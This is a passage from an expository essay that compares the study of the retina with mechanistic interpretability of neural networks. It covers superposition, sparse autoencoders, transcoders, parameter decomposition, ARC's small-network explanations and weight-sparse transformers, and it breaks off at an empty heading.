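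Two further methods had partial success. One tested whether past activity in one region of the chip improved predictions of another region's future activity. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The second method summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. However, the researchers could interpret the patterns only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

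### Objections to the chip study

One objection is that the methods were crude, and Jonas and Kording themselves call their use of them naive. They had every state of the chip, but for only three inputs, each a game starting up. If they could have run code that only added numbers, the lesions would have identified the adder. They acknowledge this, and say that a better theory would also have helped, because anyone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. The study left most of its access unused, so it is weak evidence about what full access allows, but it is good evidence for the narrower claim that more data would not have made these analyses succeed.

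A reader with the right concepts can learn far more from the same data. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a thought experiment by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about repairing a radio. A biologist buys a hundred radios, removes a transistor from each and notes which ones buzz. An engineer traces the components, draws the circuit and understands it because she knows what an amplifier looks like.

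A second objection is that a chip is neither a trained nor an evolved network. A transistor has three terminals, whereas a neuron can have thousands of inputs, and a single broken transistor can stop the whole chip. People also designed the 6502 in modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that one could describe a chip module by module and then use the wiring to assemble the hierarchy, but notes that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. These differences are a good reason not to apply the chip results directly to brains, but they give little reason to expect the same methods to do better there, because a small, orderly and noiseless device should have been the easier case.

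Lindsay proposes trained networks as a fairer test. Their units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do, and researchers can't steer an analysis towards the right answer because nobody knows beforehand what algorithm training has produced. They can still check a proposed explanation by testing its predictions experimentally. At least one of the chip results seems to hold in these networks too. Lindsay cites several studies in which how sharply single units were tuned mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists' interest in tuning would suggest. In some, sharper tuning went with worse performance.

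### A model retina open to inspection

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a network to do the job of a salamander's retina, which gave them a retina-like system with full access. Its input is a grid of 50 by 50 squares over the previous 400 milliseconds, and it has three layers:

1. The first layer has eight types of unit. Each type applies one filter at 36 by 36 positions, so the layer has 10,368 units but only eight filters.
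2. The second layer has another eight types, at 26 by 26 positions.
3. The third layer has one unit for each recorded ganglion cell, and can draw on the whole second layer.

Each layer applies its filters and then a threshold. The team chose three layers because the retina strongly cuts off weak or negative signal values at three points, the outputs of the bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells.

The researchers recorded ganglion cells while showing retinas about 50 minutes of natural photographs, which changed every second and jittered constantly to imitate small eye movements. They then adjusted the network until its third layer matched the recorded responses. On a new one-minute sequence, the network's predictions correlated with the recordings almost as well as averages from different sets of repeats of that sequence correlated with each other. That is close to the best any model could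 do with such noisy data, and well above the accuracy of models with a single filter per cell. Adding layers did not improve the predictions.

A model can predict well without working like the retina internally, so the team compared the hidden units with the 43 recorded interneurons. They ran the model on the same random checkerboard that the interneurons had been shown, and found the best match for each interneuron among the 16 hidden types. These matches were about as close as the best matches between one real interneuron and another, although the model had not been trained on any interneuron recordings. Choosing the best of many candidates makes matches look closer, but it did so in both comparisons. A more serious limitation is that the sample consisted mainly of OFF cells that the laboratory had recorded for other purposes.

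The model also matches the retina less closely than its layers suggest. Some amacrine cells matched units in the first layer, which most resembles bipolar cells. A model unit can excite some targets and inhibit others, which few retinal neurons do. The model also lacks the retina's feedback connections.

### From activations to explanations

Physiologists had already described many responses of ganglion cells to artificial stimuli. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested for these responses in models trained on natural scenes and in models trained on white noise (random black and white squares).

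| Phenomenon | What ganglion cells do | Trained on natural scenes | Trained on white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency coding | Respond sooner to a stronger flash | Present | Much weaker |
| Contrast adaptation | Become faster and less sensitive at high contrast | Present | Much weaker |
| Omitted-stimulus response | Fire when a regular flash fails to appear | Present | Absent |
| Motion reversal | Fire together when a moving bar turns back | Present | Weaker |
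| Motion anticipation | Shift their activity ahead of a moving bar | Present | Slightly weaker |
| Frequency doubling | Respond twice per cycle to a reversing pattern | Present | Similar |

To explain these responses, the team calculated how much each hidden unit contributes to the output. The obvious measure is the unit's activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, but a threshold makes the sensitivity change with the stimulus. They therefore averaged the sensitivity as the stimulus fades in from a plain grey screen:

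contribution of unit i = zᵢ × average of ∂r/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the unit's response to the full stimulus, r is the ganglion cell's firing rate, and ∂r/∂zᵢ is the change in r for a small change in zᵢ.

Suppose a ganglion cell has an excitatory input a, an inhibitory input b and a firing rate r = max(0, 2a − b − 1). If the full stimulus gives a = 3 and b = 2, then r = 3. During the first quarter of the fade, the cell is below threshold and insensitive to both inputs. After that, its sensitivities are 2 and −1, so their averages over the whole fade are 1.5 and −0.75. The contributions are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and 2 × (−0.75) = −1.5, which add up to the firing rate of 3. Using only the sensitivities at full strength would give contributions of 6 and −2, which add up to 4.

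Applied to latency coding, the method showed that stronger flashes trigger both excitation and inhibition sooner. They also produce disproportionately more inhibition, which arrives late and cuts off the end of the excitation, so the peak comes earlier. An older theory attributed latency coding to a difference in timing between the ON and OFF pathways, but in the model each pathway produced it on its own. This fits an earlier experiment in which the OFF pathway still showed latency coding after a drug blocked the ON pathway.

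The contributions suggest that two first-layer types, one OFF and one ON, drive the burst after the missing flash in the omitted-stimulus response. The balance between them changes with the flash rate, which shifts the burst to the right time. The team then built a much smaller model, with only three pathways, that reproduced the main features of the response. A person can follow this explanation, and the smaller model is the kind of check Lindsay recommends.

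However, the model's mechanism is probably wrong as an explanation of the retina. Members of the team had proposed a mechanism of this kind in 2019, and the 2024 evidence about amacrine cells cast doubt on it. The model's connections have fixed strengths, so they cannot weaken with use as those cells' synapses do. With full access to their network, the researchers could find out how it produces the response, but not whether a salamander's retina produces it the same way.

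The model was unusually easy to explain for three reasons. Because each type of unit repeats the same filter at every position, the team could average over position and reduce more than 10,000 first-layer units to eight curves. The three-layer design kept the first-layer units similar enough to bipolar cells that physiologists already had names for what they saw, such as ON, OFF, centre and surround. Above all, decades of experiments had identified phenomena to test for, along with the stimulus that produces each one and the expected response.

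### Choosing quantities and inputs

Recording every activation removes the practical problems of the retinal recordings. A researcher who studies an artificial network does not have to guess about unrecorded interneurons or average over repeats, and she can show the network a new stimulus years later. Bae and colleagues could not do that with their patch of retina, nor can Ströh and colleagues with the five fields they recorded before fixing the tissue. But Lindsay writes that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck". Neuroscientists can blame a puzzling result on a neuromodulator or on input from an unrecorded region. Researchers who study artificial networks cannot, and they often still lack an explanation.

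Researchers still have to decide which quantities to examine. When a moving bar turns back, the activations in the model's first layer follow the bar and show no sign of the ganglion cells' burst. The burst can be understood only from the contributions, which show delayed inhibition cutting the excitation short. The activations and contributions come from the same weights and input, but someone had to think of calculating the contributions. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens a network's parameters to a compiled program. An engineer can watch every value in memory while such a program runs and still have to work out which values belong together as one variable.

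The other difficulty is choosing the inputs. Researchers can run a network on any input, but not on all of them. Even if every square in the model's grid is either black or white, a single frame has 2²⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns, or more than 10⁷⁵⁰. The choice matters in training as well as in testing. Real ganglion cells respond to an object moving against its background. The first models did not, but new ones that the team trained on films of swimming fish did. The natural-scene models had learned the omitted-stimulus response from photographs that contained no regular flashes, and the team knew to test for it because physiologists had reported it in real retinas in 2007.

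## Cell types in the retina, mixed units in artificial networks

Repeated cell types make a real retina easier to explain, just as repeated filters did for Maheswaranathan and colleagues' model. Eyewire II has about 100,000 bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells, so a table of the connections among them would have about 10 billion entries. Ströh and colleagues cite roughly 130 types of neuron for most mammals, and a table of connections among types would have about 16,900. What physiologists learn about one cell also roughly applies to other cells of its type, in the same retina and in other animals.

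There is no such catalogue of types for the units of a language model. The retina has the advantage here, and Olah's list of advantages omits this point.

### How anatomists check that a type is real

Retinal cell types differ in the depth at which they branch. A ganglion cell spreads its branches at a particular level of the inner plexiform layer and can connect there only with bipolar and amacrine cells that reach the same level. In *Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina*, Krieger, Qiao and colleagues (2017) used depth to help sort the alpha cells, a group of ganglion cells with unusually large bodies. Earlier researchers had described three alpha types in the mouse. The team used mice whose alpha cells glow, which let them find the same cells in any animal, and recorded from 91 alpha cells. The cells' responses to a flashing spot fell into four clusters, including a new one whose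 cells fire a brief burst when the light comes on. Branches spread about equally wide in all four clusters, but at different depths.

Anatomists can also check a type by the positions of its cells. *Neuronal Migration and Lamination in the Vertebrate Retina* credits Wässle and Riemann with early evidence that cones, horizontal cells and ganglion cells are spaced more evenly within their own type than random points would be. This even arrangement is called a mosaic, and it presumably gives every part of the visual field access to every type. The mosaics of different types are more or less independent, so a ganglion cell's nearest neighbour is almost always of another type, as *Functional cell types in the mouse superior colliculus* notes.

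Anatomists can therefore use a mosaic to detect two kinds of mistake. If they lump two types together, some cells in the combined group will sit side by side, because the two mosaics are positioned independently. If they split one type in two, each half will have gaps where the other half's cells are. *Spatial distribution and functional integration of displaced retinal ganglion cells* reports a recent use of this test, in which researchers marked 281 candidate cells of a type called M2 and found an empty zone around each, with an effective radius of about 66 micrometres. This supported the view that the cells were a single type.

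The usual measure of evenness is the regularity index, the average distance from a cell to its nearest neighbour divided by the standard deviation of that distance. The index is about 1.9 for points scattered at random. Cell bodies cannot overlap, which by itself spaces them more evenly than random points. AII amacrine cells, which carry rod signals towards the ganglion cells, have an index of about 4, and for years anatomists took this as evidence of a mosaic. Liu, Peter and colleagues (2022), in *The mosaic of AII amacrine cell bodies in rat retina*, simulated cell bodies of realistic size, placed at random without overlaps, and could not distinguish this arrangement from the real one. The AII is still among the best-established types in the retina because its shape and connections are distinctive, so although a mosaic is good evidence for a type, the lack of one is weak evidence against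 it.

The evidence for a cell type is strongest when several criteria agree. After sorting bipolar cells by shape, Ströh and colleagues checked their positions and found that each of the 15 types formed a mosaic with very few violations. *Cell ontology in an age of data-driven cell classification* describes a study that grouped 25,000 mouse bipolar cells by gene expression and also found 15 types.

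The list of retinal cell types looks finite and nearly complete, though some entries are still doubtful. Choi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial organization of the mouse retina at single cell resolution by MERFISH*, mapped gene expression in more than 390,000 cells in place and found nearly all of the 120 or more known subtypes. In the primate retina, Kim and colleagues found that 19 types account for about 97% of the ganglion cells midway between the centre and the edge. One doubtful entry is the A17 amacrine cell, which inhibits rod bipolar cells. A17 cells form two clusters in Eyewire II that differ mainly in width, and Ströh and colleagues cannot yet say whether these are two types or one variable type.

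Mosaics are an advantage of the retina that brains in general don't share. In the mouse's superior colliculus, a brain area that receives signals directly from the retina, neurons with similar responses cluster together, and some types are absent from places where others are common.

### Three features in two units

A network researcher also needs to know what each unit responds to. Olah compares a weight to an instruction such as y = x + 5, which means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. If one unit detects wheels and another detects cars, a positive weight between them is easy to interpret. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it unclear which of those things a weight connects.

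The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has units by assigning each feature a direction, that is, a particular pattern of activation across several units. The smallest interesting case has three features in two units, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair lists the activations of the first and second units, in that order, when only that feature is present. All three features affect the first unit, so anyone who studied it alone would find a mixture of features.

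Suppose that the network only has to pass the three features on, and that the next layer reads each one along its own direction. To read a feature, the layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results, an operation called a dot product. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and the dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. For features 1 and 2, for example, it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. This gives a table of weights from feature to feature:

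| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the three 1s serve the network's task. The six entries of −0.5 exist only because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another. A reader could easily mistake them for mutual inhibition, like that between neighbouring starburst cells.

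The network can tolerate these entries as long as the features rarely occur together. If only feature 1 is present, the next layer receives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero gives the correct 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the same step gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the right features at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the next layer receives only zeros.

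An engineer also could not delete a single −0.5 by editing the network. The three directions add up to zero, so every row of the table must too, whatever weights the next layer uses. If the 1 in a row stays the same, changing one −0.5 to 0 turns the other into −1.

Olah's claim that weights have exact signs and magnitudes is therefore true of connections between units, but it is much less useful for connections between features, which an explanation has to describe. The −0.5 is as exact as the 1, but the network's task requires only the 1. Better measurement would not help, because the weights are already known exactly. The table's function is determined, but a reader can still explain it incorrectly.

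### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly studied entries like the −0.5s, which they call interference weights, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (July 2025). They define the term in more than one way. An interference weight can be the difference between the weight a network has and the weight it would have with room for every feature, or it can be a weight whose removal would not make the network's predictions worse. The −0.5s meet both definitions, since without them the network would output features 1 and 2 at full strength when both were present.

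Interference often can't be removed just by ignoring small weights, because interference weights can be large too. Some trained toy models stored five features in two units by spacing them 72 degrees apart. In this arrangement, 20 of the 25 entries in the feature table are interference. Half of these are 0.31 and half are −0.81, which is close in size to the true entries of 1. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, true weights and interference weights overlapped in size.

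Comparing networks may work better. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy model from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The true weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Similarly, retinal anatomists trust a connection more when they find it in several animals. But weights were easy to match between the toy models because their features were known. In a large language model, researchers first have to find the features, and they already extract tens of millions. The table for ten million features has 10¹⁴ entries, too many to test one at a time.

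Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note as preliminary, like a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting. They are unsure whether researchers can safely ignore interference weights, which do affect a network's output. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network fail.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found such weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. When they rewrote the model as direct connections among words, positions, features and outputs, the number of weights rose to about 331 million. For example, the model processes the word ACETYLCHOLINE in fragments. After the fragment "IN", the largest direct weight favours the ending "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever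 this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse.

The team scored each weight by how much it changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the prediction error by only 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3 at the end of training. Choosing which weights to remove by size worked much worse, because useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. This is good evidence that a large share of the feature-level weights can be ignored. But the remaining 30% are still about 100 million weights, far more than the original model had. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but not sufficient, and suspect that they need better features.

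### Sparse autoencoders

Since about 2023, the most popular tool for finding features has been the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to explain. It describes each pattern of activation x as a sum of learned directions d:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here m is usually much larger than the number of units, and zⱼ is the strength of feature j on that input. Training reduces the error of this description plus a penalty on the sum of the z's, so that only a few z's are above zero for any one input.

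Without the penalty, the description would be ambiguous. In the three-feature example, the activations (1, 0) could mean feature 1 alone at strength 1, or all three features at strengths 2, 1 and 1, because adding the same amount of all three leaves the activations unchanged. The penalty is lower for the first description, which has the smaller total strength. In a real model, however, the autoencoder also has to learn the features' directions, and nobody has a list of the true features to check them against.

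Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around this by training four designs of autoencoder on artificial activations. They generated the activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. The features recovered were mainly the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the method can work, but the other designs recovered almost none.

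The team also tested whether the standard scores would reveal this kind of failure in a real model. They trained autoencoders on language models but fixed some of the directions at random values, or kept each direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones. For example, on a test of how well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The result does not show that normal autoencoders learn nothing, because an autoencoder can still learn a good deal when its directions can move 37 degrees.

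Korznikov and colleagues also list several negative results from 2025, including poor performance on practical tasks and features that generalise badly. Other researchers have found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features.

More training data makes sparse autoencoders' features more consistent, but only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). In one set-up on Google's Gemma-2-2B model, 2% of features closely matched one in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The autoencoders could reproduce the model's activations accurately long before their features matched the reference. Bipolar cell types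 in the retina are much more consistent, since classifying the cells by shape or by gene expression gives 15 types either way.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder imitates a whole layer of units by predicting the layer's output from its input. It has many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads one direction in the input and writes another in the output, so researchers can calculate a weight from a feature in one layer to a feature in a later one without passing through the mixed units. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature write to several later layers. Turner and colleagues used an ordinary transcoder for their one-layer model, though several of its 4,096 features were still polysemantic.

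The main weakness of a transcoder is that it replaces the layer it is supposed to explain, so it can produce nearly the same output by a different procedure, as the model of the missing-flash response probably did.

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are also prone to feature splitting. If researchers allow more features, training tends to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones. In the extreme case, a transcoder would have one feature for each training example, which would make it a lookup table rather than an explanation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) saw this trend in transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, where the number of features in use rose roughly in proportion to the number available.

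Anatomists face the same question with the A17 amacrine cell, which may be one type or two. They can divide the cells into two groups and check whether each group's mosaic has gaps, or whether the groups connect to different partners. Features in artificial networks have no positions, so researchers need another way to decide when to stop splitting them.

### Parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues propose such a reason. Their method divides the model's own weights instead of its activations. It writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

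W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction v and writes one direction u, and there can be more pieces than units. Training optimizes the pieces to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any given input. The rest must be removable on that input, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

The three-feature example meets this requirement if each row of the next layer's weights is one piece. When only feature 1 is present, the pieces for features 2 and 3 both give −0.5, which the threshold turns into 0. Removing one or both of these pieces, or half of one, therefore doesn't change the output. A lookup table would fail this test because switching on the pieces that belong to other examples would spoil the output. During training, an automated adversary searches for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces.

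The team applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text. Many had recognisable roles, such as one that responded to words like "and" and "or". When the team made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests that the method avoids splitting.

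The decomposition is far from complete. With only the pieces that the method marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations could also change the output drastically by altering only pieces marked as unnecessary. Some of this sensitivity may be harmless, since the search can exploit interference that would almost never matter in practice, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness to demand. They also have not yet explained how the pieces interact at the thresholds, where much of the computation happens.

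Others have had less success with the method on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it alongside a transcoder and their own new method, on one table of weights in each of three language models. Their method links each piece of the weights to a sparse feature of the activations, and the piece is active only when the feature is. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four examples that activate a piece and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20.

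| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, the pieces produced by Bushnaq and colleagues' method were recognisable only at chance level. A rival team ran this test, using single tables of weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues had found the pieces in their own small model about as coherent as transcoder features. Still, the result suggests that the method may not scale up as it stands.

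The new method scores higher but gives less assurance that the pieces belong to the model's own computation, because it no longer requires that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped that requirement because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. They did show that the pieces are useful for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces most closely tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones.

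### Clean units and busy neurons

This contrast between distinct cell types and mixed units has exceptions on both sides. In the image classifier InceptionV1, some units detect curves and others detect cars, and researchers can interpret the weights between them directly. Olah gives a reason to expect such units, which is that a network applies its threshold to each unit separately, making it convenient to give a feature its own unit. Bushnaq and colleagues also mention work suggesting that single units are a better basis for explanation than researchers had thought.

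Designers can encourage clean units too. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports that a different activation function raised the share of units that seem understandable. Other researchers have trained models in which most weights are zero. These results show that mixed units are not inevitable, but they are little help in explaining a model trained in the ordinary way.

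Retinal neurons often have more than one function. Starburst cells release two transmitters with opposite effects, and the ganglion cells that respond to a dark, expanding shape also respond to objects that flash on. The AII amacrine cell takes part in circuits for both dim and bright light. So a cell type often doesn't signal just one feature.

The AII's functions are still easier to separate than a mixed unit's. According to Liu and colleagues, its gap junctions with ON cone bipolar cells and its inhibitory synapses onto OFF cells are on two different kinds of branches, at different depths. An anatomist can therefore see from the wiring that the cell serves several circuits, and can find the same arrangement in other animals. An artificial unit has only one activation at a time, and all of its features contribute to it.

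## How much of a fully accessible model has been explained

Researchers have explained particular behaviours in networks of every size, but whether they have explained any whole network depends on what counts as an explanation. In 2023 one team worked out the procedure a small network uses to do arithmetic. In 2026 another group, using a stricter definition, reported that the largest of its test networks that it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The group had also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters, but failed.

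### Circuits rebuilt by hand

In 2021 Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others explained how ten of InceptionV1's curve detectors work. Earlier layers detect short edges and lines at various angles. A curve detector has positive weights from line detectors whose angle matches its preferred curve at that position, and negative weights from those whose angle conflicts with it. The ten units have much the same weights, rotated to different orientations, so one rule roughly describes them all.

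The team then used the rule to set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, without training, and checked that they responded to curves much as the originals did. This is a demanding test because a vague or mistaken account would produce a detector that doesn't work. But the test covered only ten of the roughly 1,000 distinct units in InceptionV1's early vision, and those units detect a feature the team already understood.

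In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues went further and explained a whole network. It was a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and it had learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. People do similar sums on a clock, where eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. The network represents each number as angles on several circles, using sines and cosines, and combines the angles with a standard identity:

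cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add, and k takes a handful of values, one for each circle.

Suppose a is 100 and b is 20. The sum is 120, so the right answer modulo 113 is 7. When c is 7, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so every cosine is 1. When c is 8, the circle with k = 1 gives 0.998, barely below 1, but the circle with k = 40 gives −0.61. Adding the cosines from a few circles therefore makes the right answer stand out.

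Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the network's weights and activations. When they removed the parts of its activity that were not in the formula, the network performed at least as well as before. This explanation had two advantages that are unlikely to recur. Mathematicians have long known the identity, and the network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the team could check the explanation on all of them.

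### From ten parameters to 432

*AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a harder test. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

For a list of two numbers, ARC built a perfect network by hand. It has two hidden units, p and q, which start at zero. After reading the first number, x₀, the network has p = max(0, x₀) and q = max(0, −x₀), so p − q equals x₀ whether x₀ is positive or negative. After reading the second number, x₁, it has

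p = max(0, x₁ − x₀) and q = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

If p is above zero, the second number is larger, so the network outputs the first position. If q is above zero, it outputs the second. A trained network with the same design and ten parameters works in nearly the same way and gives a wrong answer for about one list in 13,000.

Under ARC's unusual definition, an explanation must provide an estimate of the network's accuracy, derived by reasoning from the weights and not by trying examples. In practice, ARC compares this estimate with sampling, or running the network on random lists and counting the errors. A good explanation should come at least as close to the true accuracy with the same amount of calculation. For the ten-parameter network, a few operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to match.

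ARC also has a test of full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. Each yes-or-no check whose answer could have gone either way costs one bit of surprise, and any success that the explanation leaves unexplained costs more. An explanation is complete when its total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network. The ten-parameter explanation cost about 40 bits:

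- 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of weights
- 4 bits for finding which of two quantities was larger in each of four cases
- 22 bits for two pairs of quantities that turned out to be equal to within one part in 2,048

Training probably had to make those pairs nearly equal to reach such high accuracy, so ARC thinks the total is about right.

The 32-parameter network handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to shorten the analysis, and its estimate roughly matched sampling. Checking cases one by one would not have been good enough, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the calculation.

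The 432-parameter network identifies the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has a good explanation of five of its 16 hidden units. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others compare the latest number with the largest of some earlier ones. ARC saw how quantities like these could solve the task. For the list 5, 9, 7, removing each number in turn leaves a largest number of 9, then 7, then 9. The smallest of these, 7, is the second-largest number in the list. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

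But the hand-built network has 22 hidden units, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to them. Most of the other 11 trained units have many connections that matter, and the small errors in describing each unit add up. So ARC had found a procedure for the task but had not shown that the trained network uses it. Readers who took up the challenge soon described more of the units, but they relied partly on patterns they had observed in the activations, whereas ARC wants an estimate deduced from the weights.

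ARC's standard, which one could call too strict, reveals a gap that the looser standard used for the curve detectors misses. Saying that the network "finds the second-largest number" implies that it is always right, but it is wrong on nearly one list in twenty, and an explanation of the network has to account for those errors too. By the looser standard, ARC's account of five units is still a respectable partial explanation.

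ARC's standard is also looser in one respect, because it does not require that a person be able to follow the explanation. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability". It has since developed fairly general estimation methods that are competitive with sampling on some mathematical problems, and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the contest's first phase had closed by mid-August 2026. Better estimates would help predict what a network does, but they would not explain a learned procedure, because a network with random weights has none.

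### Language models with few connections

If dense connections are the obstacle, researchers can train models with few of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

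They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

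The simplest circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string of text. It has 12 nodes (units or channels) and 9 edges (weights between them). In the first layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

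Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They picked all three because they looked simple, but the amount of wiring around them still varied widely.

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Edges joining those parts to the model | Confidence in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right mark | Two units and two attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Confident |
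| Close a flat or a nested list | Six channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the account | Reasonably confident |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | Seven attention channels | 100 | Believe the account is right |

The edges matter because Gao and colleagues found each circuit by starting from a task. Explaining the whole model would require starting from the weights, without knowing which tasks to look for. The team is optimistic that this would work for the first circuit but doubts it for the other two.

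Gao and colleagues' best evidence for their explanations comes from the second circuit. To tell whether a list is nested, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a cut-off. If each open bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the cut-off is 0.15, then two open brackets among ten items of text give 0.2, and the model correctly treats the list as nested. Two among 40 give 0.05, so it would treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the full model. They also predicted that extra open brackets in an earlier comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and they did. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake with long lists.

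Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect sparse models will never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, so the method cannot produce a leading model that people fully understand.

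They also tried using a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one, training the two together with translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they are the part of the work most relevant to existing models.

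Researchers dispute whether the sparse models really use the small circuits. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication by a researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reproduced the main results but also presented evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. The search requires only that the circuit work while everything else is frozen, so it could find a route that the full model does not normally rely on. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting the circuits badly damages performance, but they acknowledge that their tests are not conclusive. The bracket predictions are harder to dismiss because they came true in unpruned models.

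A more recent paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), uses an automated pipeline of language models to test whether single weights make sense across all the training text, instead of focusing on chosen tasks. This is closer to what explaining a whole model would require.

### A quarter of the prompts

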